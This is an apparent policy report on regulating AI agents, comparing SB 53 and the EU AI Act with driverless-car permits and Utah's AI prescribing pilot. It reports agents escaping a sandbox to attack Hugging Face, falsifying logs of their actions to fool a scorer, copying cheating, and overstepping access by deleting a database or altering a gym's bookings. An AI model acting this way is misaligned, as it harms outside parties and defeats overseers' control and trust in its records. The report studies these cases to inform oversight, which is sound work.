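Britain has no dedicated AI statute. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, apply the laws they already enforce to agents. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it needs developers' agreement because no law gives it a right to access them.

China has had specific rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reports for general-purpose AI mandatory by July 2025. China's 2023 rules exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they probably wouldn't cover a laboratory incident like OpenAI's,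 although general cybersecurity law might still apply.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July incident

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the agency that receives reports under California's SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for requiring one, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which leaves only the provision on deception. For a report to be mandatory under that provision, a model must have:

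- used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour;
- shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability rather than deception. The law excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

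After Snow spoke, Wijk and colleagues published their finding that some agents had falsified their recorded actions, which strengthens the case for the first condition. But the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, and it is debatable whether that program counts as one of OpenAI's controls. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet, because the limited damage fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. They also criticise the test's design, because a state often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception until it has the facts that a report would provide.

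The 15-day deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure, because OpenAI announced the break-in the day after connecting it to its agents, two weeks before a report would have been due. A lower reporting threshold might have helped more, since OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. Even then, SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short summary, so a report would not have had to explain why staff let the tests continue.

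The position in the EU is less clear. Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty already existed in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch say that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. They argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

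It is uncertain whether the Act required a report, mainly because an unreleased research model carried out most of the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover such a model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, which makes it harder to argue that the Act did not apply at all. If the research model had acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would have been weaker, even if the damage had been the same.

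OpenAI filed a formal serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Hennis doubts that the Act required the report, because its definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. But OpenAI filed no formal report on a later case known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

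The voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Hennis points out that it asks developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks, while the Act never mentions near misses. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

### Doubling times and legal timetables

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel reports that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. Over the course of a legal timetable, task length therefore grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, where n is the timetable's length in months divided by the doubling time.

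The AI Act entered into force 24 months before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Over 24 months, the length of the tasks agents can do would grow by a factor of about 11 if it doubled every seven months, or 64 if it doubled every four. At those rates, if an agent could do a one-hour task when the Act entered into force, its successors could do tasks of 11 to 64 hours when enforcement began.

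| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 1.7 to 3 | 3 to 8 times |
| Postponement of the AI Act's main high-risk duties | 16 | 2.3 to 4 | 5 to 16 times |
| AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement for general-purpose models | 24 | 3.4 to 6 | 11 to 64 times |
| AI Act, from entry into force to the main high-risk duties | 40 | 5.7 to 10 | 52 to 1,024 times |

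Task length is a poor measure of how much regulation agents need, even though these factors make the law look hopelessly slow. It describes how long the work would take a person, and a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous. The Cursor agent destroyed PocketOS's database in nine seconds, while an agent that spends a week checking spelling can do little harm. What an agent can access, how many copies are running and whether anyone can undo its actions all matter more, and none of these necessarily grows at the same rate as task length.

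Many legal duties, such as a shop's duties to its customers, also stay the same however long an agent's task is, but longer tasks affect rules that assume a person will check each step.

Broadly worded law handles this kind of change better. Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying a method, so it can apply to agents that did not exist when the EU wrote it. SB 53 lists particular harms and a particular kind of deception, and within ten months of its signing, the best-known AI incident of the year fell outside its terms. Numerical thresholds can also become outdated quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. More models pass that level as computing power gets cheaper, although the Commission can change the number without a new law.

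The drawback of broad wording is that somebody has to decide what it means. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a developer who reads "serious incident" narrowly will report less than one who reads it broadly. A broad law needs less rewriting but depends more on the people who enforce it.

### Staff and powers

The unit that evaluates models for the EU has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, probably largely the same people. They have some outside help, including from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a scientific panel of 60 experts. But the Commission appointed that panel only in June 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, according to a summary of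 *New York Times* reporting in Parekh (2026), *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is hiring more people.

The team's small size does not by itself prove that the EU cannot enforce its own law, though critics cite it as evidence. Wijk and two colleagues learned a great deal about the Hugging Face incident in six days, and a unit of 36 could do several investigations of that size at once. But OpenAI had invited Wijk's team, whereas the AI Office must supervise developers worldwide, some of which may resist, and establish facts well enough to defend a fine in court.

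Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requests for documents and access to models for evaluation among the Commission's legal powers. The Commission can also order a developer to correct a problem and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

California's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general enforces them, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Reports go to Cal OES, whose main work is responding to emergencies. Arnold and Llerena warn that if information stays inside a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update reporting rules.

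*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, is more favourable to California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. But it concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure companies report enough about serious incidents.

The federal government could do more of this testing, but a bipartisan bill to require safety tests has stalled. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore works with developers by agreement, much as the British institute does. Such agreements can produce good research as long as companies cooperate, but they are least useful when a company has something to hide.

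### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after the powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it learn about incidents that companies do not report.

The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received them, and that the Commission was investigating both companies over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).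 The new powers made a practical difference because a year earlier the AI Office could only have asked again.

The extent of the powers is still unsettled. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption excludes laboratory testing from the Act. One counterargument is that the Act does cover some unreleased models, because developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before it goes on sale.

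In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Corneließen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could remove GPT-5.6 Sol from the European market, but it would not affect the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI never put it on the market. By early December, no fine, restriction or recall had become public.

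California has been slower to use its law. Its attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can do little to check, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and Cal OES will publish its first summary only in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

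Regulators have no comparable rules to enforce for most failures of deployed agents. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's high-risk duties cover a coding agent that deletes a customer's data, so regulators usually learn of such a case only if the user complains or posts about it.

### Delay by choice

Legislatures can act quickly when they want to. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in 265 days, according to the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act but postponed part of it in less than eight months.

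The EU postponed the high-risk duties because companies need technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards were not ready. The Commission's first proposal, which CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes, would have started the duties soon after the standards or other guidance became available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law made those the fixed start dates. Late standards explain why the EU could not easily keep to August 2026, but ruling out a start before the new dates, even if the standards are ready sooner, was a political decision.

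California lacked mandatory audits in 2026 because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that required them, not because legislators had been too slow to write the rule. That earlier bill, SB 1047, reached his desk in 2024 and would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

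The incident changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but by August it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

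Federal inaction is the clearest case of political choice. Parekh notes that two members of Congress drafted the bipartisan testing bill in April, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Five months later, neither that bill nor dozens of other AI safety proposals had come to a vote. President Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax" and argues that regulation would hurt innovation and help China. More staff or faster drafting would not change that position. Some critics of state laws want federal regulation instead. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he favours a national AI safety institute with power to regulate how companies train models.

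An early rule may lock in the wrong policy, which is a serious argument for waiting. Ziosi and colleagues and the UN panel call this version of the Collingridge dilemma an evidence dilemma. SB 53, a reporting law, is supposed to ease it by producing evidence for later laws. It can do this only if it captures the incidents legislators most need to learn from, and it missed the first major one. Waiting also has little value if governments do not study the rules they already have. Dickinson writes that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and guidelines exist worldwide, and that governments and researchers have rarely tested whether they work.

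## Regulators that grant permission before use

California requires state approval to run a driverless taxi service, and Utah requires it to let an AI prescribe medicine. Each regulator therefore knows who operates the system and what it is for before the first customer uses it. Driverless cars are a fair test of whether regulators can keep pace with autonomous systems because, although they differ from software agents, both act too quickly for a person to approve each decision.

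### How California permits driverless cars

California legalised testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed driverless testing and commercial use since 2018. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

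The regulation, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe to operate. The company has to specify the roads and conditions in which its cars will drive themselves, and certify that they cannot do so anywhere else. It needs new approval to add a type of road or a new area, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

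Once its cars are in service, the company must report:

- crashes, on the same form and timetable as federal rules require;
- every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it;
- the number of miles its cars drive, every quarter;
- any police notice of a traffic violation, within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

The mileage reports let the DMV calculate the cars' failure rate per mile. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a comparable rate for AI agents. Each car must also store its sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, altered the records of their own actions.

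Many of these rules are new. Until April 2026, the DMV learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, the largest operator, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. One emergency dispatcher who called the company was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. The police notices are weaker than they sound because the rules attach no penalty to them.

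### From all or nothing to partial restrictions

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, cars run by Waymo's rival Cruise blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

That October, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate cars without a human driver, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it.

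The new rules allow the DMV to cut the number of cars a company operates, ban them from certain roads or at certain hours, or require a person on board. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. California adopted these powers 32 months after the Cruise incidents of August 2023, so its rule-making was no faster than the EU's.

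### The freeway ban on Waymo

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard" to the public, and Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

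The DMV imposed the ban six days after the first of those incidents, but Waymo's cars had also entered freeway construction zones on 18 May, 177 days before the ban. The company paused freeway rides that month to update its software, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed freeway rides later in the year. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which had therefore failed to prevent them.

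Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, but rides on city streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the DMV has given no date for lifting it.

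California acted here before anyone was hurt, whereas its AI law, SB 53, mostly requires developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred.

It also helped that the failures happened in public. Video of the car trying to pass the highway patrol had spread widely before the ban became public on 17 November. By contrast, there may be no witnesses when an agent deletes files on a company's server.

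### Waymo's crash record

Even so, Waymo reports in its own analysis that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers do. The analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo puts its rate at 0.67 such crashes per million miles and the human rate at 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers.

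Waymo took its crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government. For the human crash rate, it used police reports and mileage estimates from the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

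Independent research has produced similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower (Carrier Management, 2026). The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but Austin had a 4% increase, based on few miles. IIHS also warned that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

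Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argued in July that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reports. This is good advice for city streets, but Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about the driving that California banned. A low average can also hide a specific fault, such as failing to recognise a closed lane with people working in it. The DMV banned only freeway driving, which acted on the fault while keeping the benefit on city streets.

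### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah approved a much narrower activity. On 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but Nolla's AI decides which treatment a patient should start.

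A physician's involvement falls as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What the physician does | When the physician can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | After the patient may have started treatment |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Afterwards, and only if the case is in the sample |

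A hundred cases are enough to reveal a common mistake but not a rare one. Suppose the AI makes a certain mistake once in every 200 cases. The chance that it appears at least once in the first 100 is

1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The physician would therefore have a 61% chance of seeing a perfect record. The next 400 reviews help a lot, but by then the AI is already prescribing without prior approval.

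| How often the mistake occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | Chance of seeing it in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 | 87% | Over 99% |
| Once in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| Once in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake. A physician who spotted only half of them would have a 22% chance, rather than 39%, of finding the once-in-200 mistake in the first stage. The experiments on approving agents' actions suggest that people miss many errors, especially after a long run of harmless requests.

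Finding a mistake protects later patients only if it can halt the pilot or return it to an earlier stage, and any rule for doing so has to allow for chance. Suppose a regulator accepts one minor mistake in every 200 cases. Halting at the first minor mistake would stop an AI with that error rate in 39% of pilots of 100 patients, and halting at the second would stop it in 9%. A single mistake that could seriously injure someone should be enough to halt the pilot.

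The short list of treatments applies the principle of least privilege to prescribing, and it protects patients from mistakes that the reviews miss. The wrong cream can irritate the skin or delay a correct diagnosis, but it is less dangerous than the wrong dose of a heart medicine.

California's test mileage has the same statistical weakness. At the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's analysis, a driver would average about 0.19 such crashes in 50,000 miles. A car only as safe as a human driver would have an 83% chance of finishing the test without one. In both states, most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from monitoring it after approval.

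### What a permit gives a regulator

Both states know more about the systems they approve than an AI regulator knows about a typical coding agent.

| | Driverless cars in California | Prescribing in Utah | A general-purpose coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Driving on approved roads in approved conditions | Choosing an acne treatment from a short list | Whatever the user asks for |
| Operator | The permit holder | Nolla Health | Any customer, with settings of their own |
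| Information about failures | Reports of crashes, stuck cars and miles | Physicians' reviews | Usually only what users choose to report |
| Means of stopping it | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | The pilot depends on the state's approval | No permit to suspend |

The defined activity probably matters most, because it lets the regulator recognise a failure. A driverless car in a closed construction zone is in the wrong place, whatever the reason. An agent that deletes a database may have made a serious error or done exactly what the user wanted, and a regulator can't tell which without knowing the instructions.

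Regulators can also impose a limited remedy more easily when they regulate a defined activity. The DMV could close freeways to Waymo because Waymo's permit already distinguished between types of road. The EU can restrict or recall a model, but that would affect every product built on it, including those that had caused no problems.

A regulator can grant a permit without having the right information. State officials approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise only days before the incidents of August 2023. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, but only after discovering the misrepresentation.

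### The costs of asking first

Permits can delay products that save lives. Waymo also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The DMV approved a larger operating area on 21 November 2025, according to a map in CPUC records. CPUC (2026) ruled on the related passenger safety plan in a letter dated 14 August 2026, 266 days later. Waymo may have spent some of that time preparing its request, so the regulator may not be responsible for the whole delay.

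At the rates in Waymo's analysis, replacing ten million miles of human driving would prevent about 31 injury crashes. But nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If these empty miles meant that its cars had to drive twice as far as the people they replaced, they would prevent about 24 injury crashes.

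Those savings depend on the product being safe, which a regulator cannot assume in advance. Cruise also wanted to expand quickly. And permits have not kept driverless cars off the road. Hubbard counts more than 1.5 million Waymo rides in California in September 2026.

Permits also favour companies that have the money to wait. From 2023 to September 2025, Waymo drove an average of about 61,000 miles a day in California, so it could meet a 50,000-mile requirement in less than a day. A start-up with five test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 100 days. By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and Waymo ran the only large driverless service. The rules are probably not the main reason for this, because driverless cars are expensive to develop under any system. But a start-up selling a software agent has much lower costs, so similar requirements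 would be a greater burden on it.

Permits don't suit general-purpose agents well, because a user can change what an agent does with a single sentence. The same agent might repair a website in the morning and pay suppliers in the afternoon, and a permit for the first task would be little help in judging the second. Frequent updates need not be an obstacle. California, for example, requires a new autonomous-vehicle application for changes to roads, speeds, areas or vehicles, but not for routine software updates.

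A regulator could require permission only for particular uses, as Utah does for prescribing. This would suit activities for which people already need a licence, such as practising medicine. It would miss most of the known failures of commercial agents, which happened while the agents were fixing code, setting up cloud services or sorting email, none of which people need a licence to do.

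## Policy proposals for AI agents

Permits suit activities that a regulator can define in advance, but most known failures of commercial agents happened during general work such as coding and sorting email. Governments and researchers have proposed other measures for that kind of work and for agents used only inside laboratories, though few are binding yet. Some would put duties on companies that use agents or make agents' actions easier for outsiders to see. Others would change who pays for harm, create stronger regulators, or limit AI development.

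### Duties on companies that use agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework for companies that use agents and called it the first of its kind (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, draws on comments from more than 60 companies.

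IMDA advises companies to choose suitable tasks, limit each agent's tools and data, name the people responsible, and launch gradually after testing. It prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions, especially for riskier actions. If an agent should never delete records, the company should remove its permission to delete rather than rely on a written instruction, which was the only safeguard Replit's customer had.

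One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay in separate secure hardware, so the agent sees only reference codes. The same hardware blocks and records any action outside the authorisation. The agent could still make a mistake below the cap, but it could not empty the company's account. The case study does not measure how many errors this design prevents.

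Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States recommend stricter limits in joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that a person approve actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. It also recommends that agents be unable to write to their own logs. The Hugging Face attack, in which some of OpenAI's agents altered their recorded actions, supports this last recommendation.

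The agencies illustrate the danger of broad access with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives the agent access to its finance system, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

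For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend requiring several agents to agree and then a person to approve. The extra agents may add little protection if they run on the same model or can see each other's decisions. In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied a teammate's cheating.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that somebody had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to book further ahead than the gym allowed, then removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Even this simple task carried risk because the agent could reach a system that other people relied on. The agency advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when it deals with outside services or other users.

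All this guidance is voluntary, but organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. JumpCloud's survey suggests that practice elsewhere is often looser than the agencies advise. Governments can at least apply such advice to themselves. Australia's digital agency, the DTA (2026), published guidance on agents for government bodies in June.

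American work on standards for agents in ordinary use is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned meetings with financial services, health care and education organisations about the problems they face with agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 5 February, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. Nearly nine months later, the same team was setting out general principles in a series of blog posts (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

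Federal agencies moved faster on laboratories. In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, they published voluntary advice on securing the environments where developers test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

### When a person should have to approve an action

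Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its own experiment supports this, since paid testers blocked only 14% of dangerous commands. But neither IMDA nor the six cybersecurity agencies recommend approval of every action. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work "impractical at scale" and reserves approval mainly for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Anthropic also recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which actions should need approval and whether the law should require it.

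If people had to approve only irreversible actions, reviewing them would take little time. In Anthropic's sample from its public API, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, ten agents taking a combined 600 actions an hour would need about five approvals an hour. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds per decision when they saw the most informative prompts, so five approvals would take less than three minutes. Reviewing all 600 actions at 30 seconds each would take five hours.

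Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of approval requests would not guarantee good decisions. A law that required only a click of approval might leave a company with little protection and a record showing that someone had approved the harmful command.

IMDA therefore recommends that companies audit their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Very few rejections or very quick decisions may be signs of rubber-stamping. The rejection rate is as ambiguous here as it is for Claude Code's users, so planting a few known mistakes would be a better test. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

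Delays and backups protect people without relying on anyone's attention. If PocketOS had kept its backups where the agent could not reach them, it could have restored the database even after a careless approval. These measures cannot take back a sent email or a leaked password, so approval is still useful for such actions.

### Identifiers, registers and logs

An identifier connects an agent's actions to the company responsible for them. The six cybersecurity agencies recommend that a company give each agent its own cryptographic key and list the agent in a register with its permitted tasks. The agent would use the key to prove its identity to a service, which would reject any agent not on the register and any request outside the agent's role. If a shop's refund agent malfunctioned, staff could cancel its key while the agents taking orders kept working. Some platforms in the AI Agent Index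 lack that option.

Companies can set up such registers with existing security technology. Identifiers that outsiders can read are more ambitious. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. If the gym assistant had carried a public identifier, the gym could have reported it to its developer or blocked it. Some developers have designed their agents to pass for ordinary browsers and would have to change that.

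Identifiers work only when the agent uses its own. The Cursor agent reached PocketOS's database with an access key it had found in the company's code, so a log organised by key would have shown the wrong user. The cybersecurity agencies recommend keys that expire when a task ends, which would leave fewer working keys for agents to find. Criminals could still run agents without identifiers. Public identifiers also create a privacy risk, because a company could follow one agent across many websites and learn a great deal about its user.

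Logs help only if investigators can make sense of them. The agencies warn that records of long tasks can be very large and repetitive, and that a tool may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. Wijk and colleagues needed AI agents to review the records of the Hugging Face attack. More logging without better ways to search the logs could raise storage costs while adding little oversight.

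In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) wants developers to register their most advanced models with the government before deployment. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission of such models. A register lists models and the companies responsible for them, but not the agents built on them. It might also omit a model that a developer never intends to deploy, such as the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. August, who audits AI systems for a living, also wants independent audits that cover test environments.

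### Incident reporting modelled on aviation

August argues that developers should have to report incidents by a fixed legal deadline. Her first example is what she calls a near miss, at a university that hired her to check an AI agent. The agent was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but it had begun opening students' personal records. It did nothing further with them. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody made an official record, because no rule required one. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have applied either, since the agent was not a high-risk system and caused no harm.

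Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting because airlines and pilots report near misses as well as accidents. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes are not covered. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The EU goes further and requires pilots and others to report certain dangerous events within 72 hours.

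An equivalent reporting system for agents might have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer could have reported it to an outside body without first persuading the company's leaders that it mattered. That body would also have needed the expertise to recognise the danger and the authority to act, which a reporting system does not provide by itself.

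*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers AI agents in training and testing, and may also apply to agents in use. It defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The definition does not require injury, financial loss or deception, so it would cover the Hugging Face attack, which California officials concluded developers did not have to report under SB 53. The agencies recommend that developers notify the government and anyone affected, and then share information publicly. The practices are voluntary, so a company could still choose not to report.

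The number of reports could overwhelm a regulator. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If they sent 20,000 reports to the EU unit that evaluates models, and each took an hour to read, the unit's 36 staff would need about 14 weeks of full-time work. A workable system would need short standard forms, automatic grouping of similar reports and a fast route for serious ones.

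Incidents are also easier to notice in aviation than in AI. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, whereas OpenAI learned of its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal only when it reviewed past runs. A rule requiring AI companies to report incidents would therefore also need to require them to look for incidents. Companies could do this by regularly searching a sample of their agents' records, as Anthropic did with its test runs.

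### Liability

A company that has to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to check them. If customers bear most of the loss, the company may save money by skipping checks, as in the example based on Catalini and colleagues' model. Liability could make the company bear that loss without a regulator having to choose its checks.

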